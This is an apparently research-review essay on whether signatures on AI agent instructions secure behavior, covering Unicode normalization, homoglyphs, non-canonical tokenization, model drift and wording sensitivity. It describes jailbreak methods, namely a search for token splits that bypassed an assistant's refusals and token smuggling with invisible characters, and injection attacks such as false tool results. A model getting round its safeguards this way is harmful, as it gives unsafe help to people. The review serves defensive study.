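Every remedy has drawbacks. Kain and colleagues suggest formats without dynamic content, but they would hesitate to certify any format as safe and doubt that users would accept the restriction. Signing everything that affects the display may not be feasible. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, think signing a picture of the page works well, though pictures use more bandwidth and are less flexible than editable documents. They also cite earlier work in which replacing a font made the same file display different meanings on different computers.

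When the recipient is a language model, F_V includes the tokenizer and outputs a list of numbers. The manager's sentence avoids the problem of changing content because it is plain text with no macros or links. Alsaid and Mitchell give plain ASCII as an example of a format that is safe to sign. ASCII is a code for English letters, digits and common symbols, and her sentence uses only those characters. If she writes "café" or "10²", she needs Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's writing, and plain text becomes less simple.

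### One letter, two sequences of bytes

Unicode gives each character a number, called a code point. UTF-8 then turns each code point into between one and four bytes, as Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, explains. For some characters Unicode offers more than one sequence of code points. A program can store "é" as a single code point or as an ordinary "e" followed by an accent that combines with it:

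é as one code point: C3 A9

e plus a combining accent: 65 CC 81

The letter "é" can be stored as two different byte sequences. Both should look the same on the screen, but they have different digests. Suppose the manager signs an instruction about café mugs, and a database later converts the "é" from one form to the other. The verifier will reject the instruction although no reader could see a difference. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, because nobody acts on a text she didn't sign.

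Unicode normalization removes such differences by rewriting equivalent sequences as one standard sequence. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2019) states that equivalent strings have "a unique binary representation" once normalized. Software can therefore test whether two strings are equivalent by normalizing both and comparing the bytes.

Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, like the two forms of "é", represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers pairs like a raised "²" and an ordinary "2". Each kind has two normalization forms, for four in total. The decomposed form splits characters into their parts, and the composed form then rejoins the parts where possible.

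| Form | Equivalence | Parts | "é" becomes | "10²" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | Split | 65 CC 81 | 10² |
| NFC | Canonical | Split, then joined | C3 A9 | 10² |
| NFKD | Compatibility | Split | 65 CC 81 | 102 |
| NFKC | Compatibility | Split, then joined | C3 A9 | 102 |

Any of the four would solve the problem with the café mugs. If N is the chosen form, the manager's software signs

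σ = Sign(sk, H(N(m)))

and the verifier normalizes the text it receives before hashing it. The signature then covers every text that N turns into the same result. With NFC or NFD, these texts should all look alike. With the other two, "10²" and "102" share a signature, although the first means one hundred and the second means one hundred and two. The same rule turns "10⁶", a million, into "106".

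Suppose a manager's instruction uses "10²" and the shop normalizes the text with NFKC before hashing it. If the model receives the normalized text, it reads "102". If it receives the original text, an attacker can replace "10²" with "102" without breaking the signature. The usual advice for signed documents is to use only the data that the verifier hashed. This prevents the swap, but the model still receives "102" instead of the manager's "10²".

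Di Cristofaro describes compatibility equivalents as sharing the same abstract meaning, but Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, say that they can differ in both meaning and appearance. Moe and Roald's description is safer for instructions, because a raised "2" may be the same digit as an ordinary one when it stands alone but is an exponent after "10". They recommend NFC for most research on text because it is compact and doesn't change how the text looks. NFC also seems the best choice for signed instructions, unless they are left unnormalized, as Gutmann would prefer.

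### Letters that only look alike

Normalization unites different codes for the same character, so it doesn't help with homoglyphs, which look alike but are different characters with different code points. In many fonts, the Latin letter H looks exactly like a Greek capital eta and a Cyrillic capital en. The three letters have different sounds and different lowercase forms (h, η and н), so replacing them all with the Latin letter would corrupt Greek and Russian text.

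Normalization therefore doesn't always match what readers see. NFKC converts "10²" to "102", although readers can easily tell the two apart, and no normalization form merges the three letters that look the same to them.

Homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but are encoded differently, can mislead a signer even when the cryptography and the verifier work correctly. Suppose a shopper approves a mandate that she thinks lets her agent buy from a shop she knows, but one letter of the name comes from another alphabet, so the mandate names a different shop. When that shop presents a cart, the names match byte for byte and her signature is valid, even though she misread the name on the screen.

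Unicode publishes a list of characters that people might confuse, for use in detecting security problems, and another of characters that often look identical in typefaces. The screen where a user approves a mandate could use both lists to warn of lookalikes. The warnings can't be perfect, because resemblance depends on the font and some legitimate names mix alphabets. Even ASCII has lookalikes, such as a capital "I" and a small "l" in many fonts, which could matter in a product code.

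Programs also disagree about such text. Di Cristofaro ran a short sentence containing emoji and lookalike letters through three programs for studying language. A person would count eight items in the sentence, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13.

Graves found in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) that models can also respond to characters that people cannot see. "Token smuggling" is a name for attacks that exploit differences in how a filter and a model read the same text. If the manager pasted text with an invisible character into her instruction before signing it, her signature would protect that character too.

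### One text, many token sequences

After the software has settled the characters, the tokenizer cuts them into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut the word "tokenization" into

[token, ization]

If the vocabulary also contains the shorter pieces, the following tokens spell the same word:

[token, iza, tion]

A word of 12 letters has 11 places to cut, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to divide it. A real vocabulary allows only some of them, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text. In symbols, if κ turns tokens back into text, the possible token sequences for a text x are

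T(x) = { t : κ(t) = x }

A signature on x is equally valid for every member of T(x), because they all produce the same bytes.

In normal use, a model receives only one of these sequences, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text. To tokenize a new text, it splits the text into bytes and makes the same joins in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. Researchers call this sequence of tokens the canonical tokenization, and models are trained almost entirely on it.

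Zheng and colleagues then tested three small models on 20 benchmarks using other members of T(x), which they made by cutting each text either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

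This is impressive for input the models had hardly ever been trained on. Models that scored better on normal text also handled odd tokens better, so today's much stronger models would probably do well. But the percentages compare average scores. A model could keep its average while getting different questions right, and the manager needs the model to treat one particular instruction the same way each time.

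The models seem to read words split into unusual tokens by treating them as misspelled. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama to repeat such a word and correct any typos, it succeeded 92% of the time. When they asked it to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually, it was right 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

An unusual tokenization can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits a limit of $1000 into "100" and "0", whereas people group digits from the right, as in 1,000. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right in sums with ten-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The text and any signature on it would have been the same under both tokenizations.

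Those tests were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. With random tokenization, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its normal score on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. A test in English could therefore overstate how well a model would handle the same instruction in another language.

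### The effect of a single cut

Benchmark scores can hide small changes, because an answer counts as right or wrong however close the model came to the other. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured probabilities instead. They took 20 sentences and a fixed continuation y for each, cut one token of the sentence in two, and recorded how the probability of y changed. If t_c is the canonical sequence and t the sequence with one extra cut, their measure is

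Δ = ln P(y | t_c) − ln P(y | t)

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. A rise of one nat means the model assigns the continuation a probability about 2.7 times lower.

Across all 526 cuts that the vocabulary allowed, the median change made the continuation about 10% less probable (0.11 nats), though 39% of the cuts made it more probable. The largest drop in probability came from cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a river carving a canyon. This made the continuation about 56 times less probable (4.02 nats), which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 0.9%.

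Most cuts hardly matter, but a few matter a great deal, and those are hard to predict. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the changes from the sentence and seven features of the cut, such as how rare the word was, but together these explained only about a fifth of the variation. The experiment used OLMo-2-7B before it was trained as an assistant, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a finished product.

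They also tested the assistant version of the model on 200 harmful requests. With canonical tokens, it gave no unsafe answers. When software searched for the most damaging token sequence for each request, 40% of the answers were unsafe. Without a search, many random cuts produced unsafe answers in about 23% of attempts. Another model judged the answers. In a hand check of answers from an earlier run, about 30% of those it had flagged did not give harmful help. Even allowing for such errors, the model's behavior changed substantially while the bytes of the text stayed the same.

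The model's internal activity suggests why. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from this activity. It recognized every harmful request with canonical tokens, but only 32% with the most damaging tokens. A similar classifier for the request's topic did no worse with these tokens than with random cuts. The model apparently still represented the topic but lost much of the signal that normally leads it to refuse. When the researchers added that signal back, the model refused 79% of the requests it had answered unsafely.

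### Training models to ignore the cuts

Wolf and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call consistency training. They keep a frozen copy of the model and give it a prompt x with canonical tokens. A second copy gets the same prompt with different tokens, and training pushes it to behave as the frozen copy did. In one version, the frozen copy writes an answer y, and the difference between the two copies is

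d(t) = Σ_j KL( P_frozen(· | t_c, y_<j) ‖ P_trained(· | t, y_<j) )

where y_<j is the answer before its jth token and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each prompt, they try eight random tokenizations and train on the two with the largest differences, along with the canonical one. The loss is the average of these three:

L = ( d(t_c) + d(t₁) + d(t₂) ) / 3

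The canonical term is meant to keep the model's normal behavior roughly unchanged. The method needs no human labels because it uses the model's own behavior as the standard.

They alter the tokens of the prompt but never those of the answer, and they prove that this choice affects the lowest error a model can reach. The way a prompt is split into tokens carries no information about the right answer, so a model that ignores the split can still do as well as before. If the answer's tokens varied at random, the model would also have to predict the random splits, and its lowest possible error would rise by exactly the entropy of those splits, a measure of their randomness.

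The next table shows the results of this version on three small models. The search for damaging tokens started afresh against each trained model.

| | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers after the search | 40% → 2% | 32% → 0.5% | 38.5% → 9.5% |
| Score for following instructions | 68% → 64% | 69% → 48% | 73% → 50% |
| Score for school mathematics | 82% → 79% | 76% → 68% | 75% → 65% |
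| Safe requests refused | 6.5% → 6.8% | 6.2% → 16.3% | 6.5% → 5.2% |

The training greatly reduced the weakness, but it lowered the two smaller models' scores on a test of following instructions by about 22 points. This would be a bad trade for the manager, who wants the model to be consistent so that it will follow her instruction. Another version of the training, which matches the copies' internal activity while they process the answer, lowered those models' scores by about 13 points. The proof shows that the best possible model loses nothing, so better training might avoid these losses, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a real training run will.

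The benefit also depended on the training examples. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced OLMo's unsafe answers only from 40% to 31.5%. The training did carry over to spelling mistakes, which it hadn't included. When harmful requests contained eight random wrong letters, the original OLMo answered unsafely 19.5% of the time and the trained one never did. But the training did not make the models more robust to every irrelevant difference, since an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt became more successful on OLMo and Gemma.

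### Fixing the characters and the tokens

An engineer might reply that none of this training is necessary. The shop can decide which characters an instruction may contain, choose a normalization form and a tokenizer, and insist on the canonical tokens. The manager's signature can cover these choices along with the message:

σ = Sign(sk, H(m ‖ D))

where D is a digest of the list of permitted characters, the normalization rules and the tokenizer's files. Just before the model runs, ordinary code checks the signature, rejects any character that isn't on the list, and confirms that the model is about to receive exactly

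t = τ(N(m))

where τ is the canonical tokenizer. If even one token differs, the code stops.

This reply is largely right. Every step is deterministic, and a short list of permitted characters excludes invisible ones and most homoglyphs. It also prevents the attacks on tokens, which, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, require control over the token numbers. People who run an open model have that control, as do customers of services that accept token numbers directly. Somebody who types a complaint into the shop's web form does not, because the shop's tokenizer splits her text in the canonical way.

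The method is even simpler for signed rules, because an amount in cents needs only the ten digits and code compares it as a number, without using tokens. Shop and product names still need care, but mainly when somebody approves them.

Some practical problems remain. Developers sometimes change a tokenizer after training a model, for example to remove rarely used tokens or support another language, and Ghosh and Jyothi point out that the same text then gets different tokens. The check would reject every instruction signed for the old tokenizer, so the manager would have to sign them all again. If another company runs the model, she may also have no way to confirm which tokens its servers used.

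The tokens can also depend on the neighboring text. If the shop's software joins the instruction directly to the next document, the tokenizer may combine the last characters of the instruction and the first characters of the document into a single token. The software can prevent this by tokenizing each part separately and putting a reserved token between them.

An agent also reads its own earlier output, and models don't always write canonical tokens. In one experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a model trained only on canonical tokens still produced a non-canonical one about once in 10,000. If the agent saves its notes as text and tokenizes them again later, it may not get back the same tokens. Storing the tokens themselves would avoid this.

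A short list of allowed characters is hardest on the people who have to write with it. The shop can ask its manager to write instructions in plain ASCII, but a customer called Muñoz has a name that ASCII can't spell, and a manager in Athens or Mumbai would need a longer list. A rule against invisible characters would also break some emoji apart. Di Cristofaro shows that a single emoji on the screen can consist of several characters joined by invisible ones.

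The manager also can't read token numbers, so her computer still has to turn them into letters. With a limited set of characters and a clear font, she can be fairly sure she is reading the letters that the model's tokens spell. She still can't tell from them whether the model will give $30 or $100 to a customer whose $30 mug is broken.

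## Whether the same text produces the same behavior

Even if the shop fixes the characters and tokens, so that the model receives exactly the sentence the manager signed, that sentence might still lead to different refunds on a second try or with a newer model. Whether another sentence with the same meaning would lead to the same refunds is a separate question, with different consequences for signing.

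### One instruction, twenty models

AI companies often replace their models. Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo tested how such replacements affect responses to a fixed instruction. In November 2026, twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The conference had not yet decided which papers to accept, so no model could know the outcome.

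Each model received the text of a paper, the conference's review form and one sentence of guidance saying that most submissions are not accepted and that the model should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. It had to rate the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as accepting the paper. Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews of the 24 papers in the main sample.

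Claude Opus 4.6, from February, accepted 82% of the papers. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5, from September. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 79%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 8%. OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29%. A new version doesn't always bring a large shift. Of the eleven steps between generations that Guo compared, six lowered the share by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less.

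Chance can matter with so few papers, so Guo repeated the comparison on papers drawn at random. Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. When Guo ran the same version twice on the main sample, the decision changed for between one and five papers.

Guo also changed the instruction, and then the client, which is the program that passes the instruction to the model.

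| Change | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| No sentence of guidance | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Guidance to accept about the top 30% | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| Client's own instructions cut to one line | 57% | 12% | 43 |

(The gaps cover only papers that both versions reviewed, so they can differ slightly from the difference between the columns.)

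No change moved either version more than 25 points from where it started, while the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points. Measuring from the starting point slightly understates the variation, because Opus 4.6 ranged from 57% to 95% across the four rows. That 38-point range is still smaller than the smallest gap between the versions.

The third row matters most for signing. The instruction explicitly said to give roughly the top 30% of papers a 3 or a 4, yet one model version accepted 92% and the other 12%. Each model saw one paper at a time and couldn't rank them, which partly explains why both missed the target. The same signature on this instruction would have been valid for both versions.

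The versions differed in the content of their critiques as well as in strictness. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate the other's. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered acceptance by 35 points on average. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's complaints and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so Opus 5.5 was mostly not inventing faults.

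Reviewing papers is a hard case because human reviewers disagree a great deal even when they read the same form. Across the conference, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. A model has much less room for interpretation when a customer has a smashed kettle, though I would expect a dented box to be closer to paper reviewing.

### Why two runs differ

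A few papers changed sides in Guo's repeated runs although the version and the instruction were the same. One cause is sampling, which the temperature T controls. If z_i is the model's score for a possible next token i, the probability of that token is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If one token decides whether a refund is $80 or $100, and the probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.97 and 0.03, halving the temperature reduces the chance of $100 to about one in a thousand. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the more probable token.

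A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical results, because computers round. The model's scores are sums of many numbers, and with rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that rounding alone doesn't fully explain the differences. The same additions in the same order always give the same result, but a server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order. The manager's result can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the service is.

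Such tiny differences rarely matter when the model strongly favors one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of hardware and found negligible effects on probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that prevents this by producing bit-for-bit identical outputs even when the batches vary.

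How much repeated runs differ depends on both the model and the decision. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent each of 285 prompts to nine models four times. In one prompt, a healthy girl plays in ankle-deep seawater, a camera lies in the same water, and a robot must choose which to deal with first. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not conflict on 92% of the prompts, compared with 25% for MiniMax M3. On ten further prompts, where the person or animal was the one at greater risk, both models chose consistently every time.

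### Changes behind an unchanged name

Guo compared model versions with different names, so a shop could notice the new name and test again. If the model changes but keeps its name, the shop gets no such warning.

A model alias, such as "gpt-4o", can move to a newer version whenever the provider updates it, while a snapshot name includes a date and is supposed to stay with one version. *LLM Code Smells*, a 2026 catalogue of common faults in software built on these models, lists reliance on an alias as a fault because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind it can all change without notice.

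Providers do change the model behind an alias. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek has offered since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. DeepSeek recorded the upgrade in its public changelog, so this wasn't a silent update, which the paper defines as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users get. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one alias, two months apart. By the second test, the model's mix of harmful and helpful conduct over long chats had flipped.

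Kaplan complains that studies like this don't state how small a change they could detect. He proposes first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent change is noise. He notes that an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to this by reporting that answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

The clearest silent changes are ones the company later explained. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 when users of X received a version of Grok, xAI's model, with an altered system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's text, so it can be changed without changing the model. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

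Chauvin and colleagues also looked for changes themselves. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary even when a service hasn't changed, so they used a statistical test to check whether the averages had shifted. It flagged nine likely changes among 14 services at the provider Fireworks, and 11 among 71 at Chutes. But the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It can also detect a single step of extra training, which might not change the outcome of any refund request.

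Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to judge an agent that was learning which styles of answer win approval. In eight runs in May 2026, learning on one kind of task strongly affected the agent's preferences on another, averaging 1.18 on Liu's scale. In June, eight runs under the same snapshot name all gave exactly zero. Liu calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation.

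This evidence is weak because Liu reached the model through an intermediary, which could have supplied a different model or had a fault. Eight exact zeros look rather like a fault. On June 27, Liu used another service to reach the same named snapshot and saw the strong effect again. Models do change under aliases, but Liu's experiment gives little reason to think that OpenAI secretly changed a dated snapshot.

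### How much does wording matter?

Older research suggested that texts with the same meaning often produce different behavior. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues that found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in details that don't change a question's meaning, such as separators, capital letters and spacing.

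Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the effect comes from rigid scoring. If a prompt asks for "(1)" instead of "A", a scoring program may mark a correct answer as wrong. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and scored the answers both with rigid rules and with another language model that looked for the right meaning. On one science benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (They also report a range of 17 points for the second set of scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation.)

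That largely explains the big swings in the average score, but individual answers were less steady. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The answers from all 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% of the hardest science questions. Sadrieh found the same pattern in four models. No phrasing was best or worst everywhere, and the interaction between the phrasing and the particular question accounted for 54% of the per-question variability. For the shop, two wordings might lead to the same number of refunds but for different customers.

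The templates also sometimes differed in their instructions about the answer. The questions stayed the same, but some templates asked for a letter and others for a number.

Work from 2026 has found that rewording an instruction can have anything from a huge effect to almost none. *Rephrase Before You Act* tested models that control robots, with 50 trials for each phrase in one set of tasks. One model succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". This pair comes from the paper's list of significant differences, so it isn't typical. The researchers had removed cases that the scene made ambiguous, and the two phrases don't seem to differ in meaning in any way that would justify leaving the stove off.

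At the other extreme, *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded the rules for using tools in a forecasting system, and accuracy moved by at most 1.95 points, in no consistent direction. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reworded the instructions for models that imitate participants in psychology experiments. Scores moved by at most 8.8 points, whereas they differed by more than 32 points between agent designs. Both papers kept the content of the original instructions, but their results are averages, so individual answers could have changed without moving the scores much.

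In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. They reworded each grading prompt four ways and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Who grades | Grading prompt | Temperature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Unchanged | Near zero | 0.89 |
| Models | Unchanged | 0.7 | 0.39 |
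| Models | Reworded | Near zero | 0.40 |
| People | Reworded | – | 0.80 |

(For the third row, the detailed results give 0.40, but the running text gives 0.24.) Agreement varied widely by task. With reworded prompts, it was 0.69 when models decided whether evidence supported an answer, but 0.28 when they graded open-ended answers for general quality.

Those prompts were close in meaning but not identical. For example, "understandable" in one prompt became "clear and easy to comprehend" in its rewording, and a tax form can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Three people compared each pair of prompts and gave an average equivalence rating of 76 out of 100. But people who graded with the same rewordings agreed far more than the models did, so the small differences in meaning can't be the whole explanation. The second row also calls for caution, because ordinary sampling changed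 the grades about as much as rewording did.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Read and Ignore*. They put agents in folders of public-service records with instructions as loose as "Do what you want." In one setting, 60% of runs with the small model Qwen2.5-7B included a statement that it needed an instruction. That share fell to 0% with one rewording and rose to 100% with another. Each percentage comes from at most 15 runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the share of runs that produced something from 53% to between 80% and 100%, but repeating the original wording also raised it to 100%. The kind of output each model produced was steadier. Llama, for example, wrote empty boilerplate under every rewording.

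A better test changes the meaning in one version and only the wording in another. Li and colleagues did this to sentences in the models' reasoning, such as a claim that living things come before property. When the claim was removed, three Qwen models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often. A paraphrase that kept the claim had no such effect.

It takes work to establish that two sentences mean the same thing. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people compared 328 pairs of instructions without knowing any model's results, and disagreed about 39. On review, 30 of the 39 were equivalent, eight left it unclear which object the instruction meant, and one had replaced a fork with a tine.

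Changing the form of a question can reverse a model's answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten leading models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extra reasoning off, scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both. The models' numerical ratings showed clear leanings on many of the dilemmas, so indecision, which could make two "no" answers reasonable, doesn't fully explain the pattern. Those ratings varied little with wording and mostly matched the decisions the models wrote in their own words. The shop would therefore do better to have the model write out its decision than to ask "Should we reject this refund?"

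### A reason to sign the exact words

As with unusual tokenizations, many changes of wording have little effect on a model's behavior, and a few have a large one. This is a problem for anyone who wants a signature to protect meaning, but it is a decent argument for signing text. If the manager tests her sentence on old complaints and likes the results, they are evidence about that exact wording. Another agent might later condense it to "Damaged items: refund, max $100". A person would see no difference, but the model might decide some complaints differently. Checking the signature on the original would reveal the change, while a looser signature that accepted any text with the same meaning would not.

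The argument works only if someone has tested the wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, the robot fails 94% of the time when told to "turn on the stove", so an operator who signs that instruction protects wording that usually doesn't work.

Guo's results are harder to reconcile with the case for signing. Most of the verdicts changed even though the words were identical, so exact text was not enough to determine the behavior.

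### Fixing the model as well

The shop could also keep the model unchanged. The manager's signature could cover a digest of the model's files, the system prompt, the temperature and the software that runs the model. A program would check these and refuse to start the model if anything differed. If the shop runs an open model on its own computers, with software whose results don't depend on batch size, the same input then gives the same output every time. Nobody can switch to a new version unnoticed, the manager's test results stay relevant, and an auditor can rerun any decision.

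The settings must include how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful.

A company that rents its model can't do all this, because it sees only the model's name, not its files. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. All of them offer versioned names, and five document a name that customers can pin. But none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed doesn't keep the same version in service. The test by Chauvin and colleagues could check a model for changes at a cost of about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services they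 could reach through a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs.

Providers also retire models. Kozachek and Srivastava used Claude Sonnet 4 for their main experiment, but their provider stopped serving it before they finished, so they switched to Sonnet 4.5. In one repeated test, the share of runs in which the model wrote a file contradicting the records rose from 13% to 40%. The test had only 15 runs per model, and the client also changed. Still, a shop in the same position would have to switch models or stop using one, regardless of what its manager had signed.

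Even a perfectly frozen model repeats itself only on identical input, and the shop rarely gets the same complaint twice. If one customer writes that the box was dented and another that the packaging had a dent, the model may treat them differently for no good reason, even when neither customer is trying to mislead it. Fixing the random numbers ensures that if the model pays $100 for a particular $30 mug, it will pay $100 again when rerun on the same complaint, but it doesn't make mistakes rarer across different complaints.

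Freezing a version also means missing any improvements in the next one. Guo recommends that anyone who relies on a model's scores use a fixed version, report which one it is, and check any cutoff against human decisions whenever the version changes. Setting a separate cutoff for each version can easily remove some of the disagreement between them. When Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each accepted the top 30% of papers in their own ranking, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. The manager could likewise repeat her test on old complaints with each new version, and sign again only if she likes the results.

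## Whether a valid signature shows that an action is what the user wanted

Fixing the wording, the tokens and the model makes an agent's behavior easier to repeat, but the user still wants to know whether the agent did what she asked for. An agent may misstate her wish before she signs, for example by writing size 7 for a shopper who wears size 9. Or the signed text may be right and the agent may depart from it, as when a model refunds an intact kettle despite the manager's sound instruction. Somebody could also change the text in between. The chance of a wrong action is therefore at most a sum:

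P(wrong action) ≤ P(signed text misstates the wish) + P(text changes after signing, unnoticed) + P(action departs from the signed text, unnoticed)

A signature makes the chance of an unnoticed change to the signed text negligible. If the text consists of rules, code that tests each action against them can reduce the chance that an action breaks a rule unnoticed. Neither helps if the signed text doesn't say what the user wanted.

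### An experiment with signed requirements

*Signed but Not Safe* reports an experiment that measures these risks separately. One agent reads a request and writes instructions for two workers, each of which proposes part of the answer. A merging agent then combines the proposals into a decision. One task is a fictional IT request in which granting administrator rights requires a security review, and a security review rules out remote access for a vendor. The team wants to grant both the rights and the access, so an agent that loses track of a rule has a reason to break it. Each request also contains a withdrawn draft rule and six irrelevant sentences.

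In the signed version, the first agent copies every mandatory requirement word for word and adds a rule in a small formal language, such as

security_review = 1 → vendor_vpn = 0

Ordinary code drops any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose rule is malformed, and signs the rest. It later tests the merging agent's decision against every rule. If the decision fails, the agent gets one chance to repair it, and if it fails again, the system does nothing. A decision counts as unsafe if the system carries it out and it breaks one of the original requirements, whatever the signed list contains.

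The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers ran 48 tasks under five conditions with six ways of passing on the requirements, for a total of 1,440 runs. In one condition nothing interfered, and in another a model shortened the instructions on the way. The other three were attacks. In the first, a relay altered a requirement in transit. In the second, one worker received a false tool result saying that the requirement had changed. In the third, the merging agent received a false note saying that the requirement was only advice. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an unsafe decision for five of the six ways.

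| Condition | Free text | Fixed format | Fixed format, model checks | Unsigned rules, code checks | Signed rules, code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Shortened on the way | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Altered in transit | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False tool result | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
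| False note to merging agent | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Across the three attacks, the average fell from 69.4% with the fixed format to 35.4% with unsigned rules and 9.0% with signed rules. Testing decisions in code therefore removed 34 points, and signing removed another 26. Signing helped only against the attack in transit. When a relay altered an unsigned rule, the code tested the decision against the altered rule and approved it. The system detected every alteration to signed rules and stopped before the workers began.

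The system became safer mostly by refusing to act. With no interference, signed rules and the fixed format each led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs. But the signed system refused to act in 39.6% of runs, while the fixed-format system always went ahead. When a relay altered a requirement, the signed system completed no tasks. This is probably a good trade-off for payments or access rights, as long as a person is available to handle the refusals.

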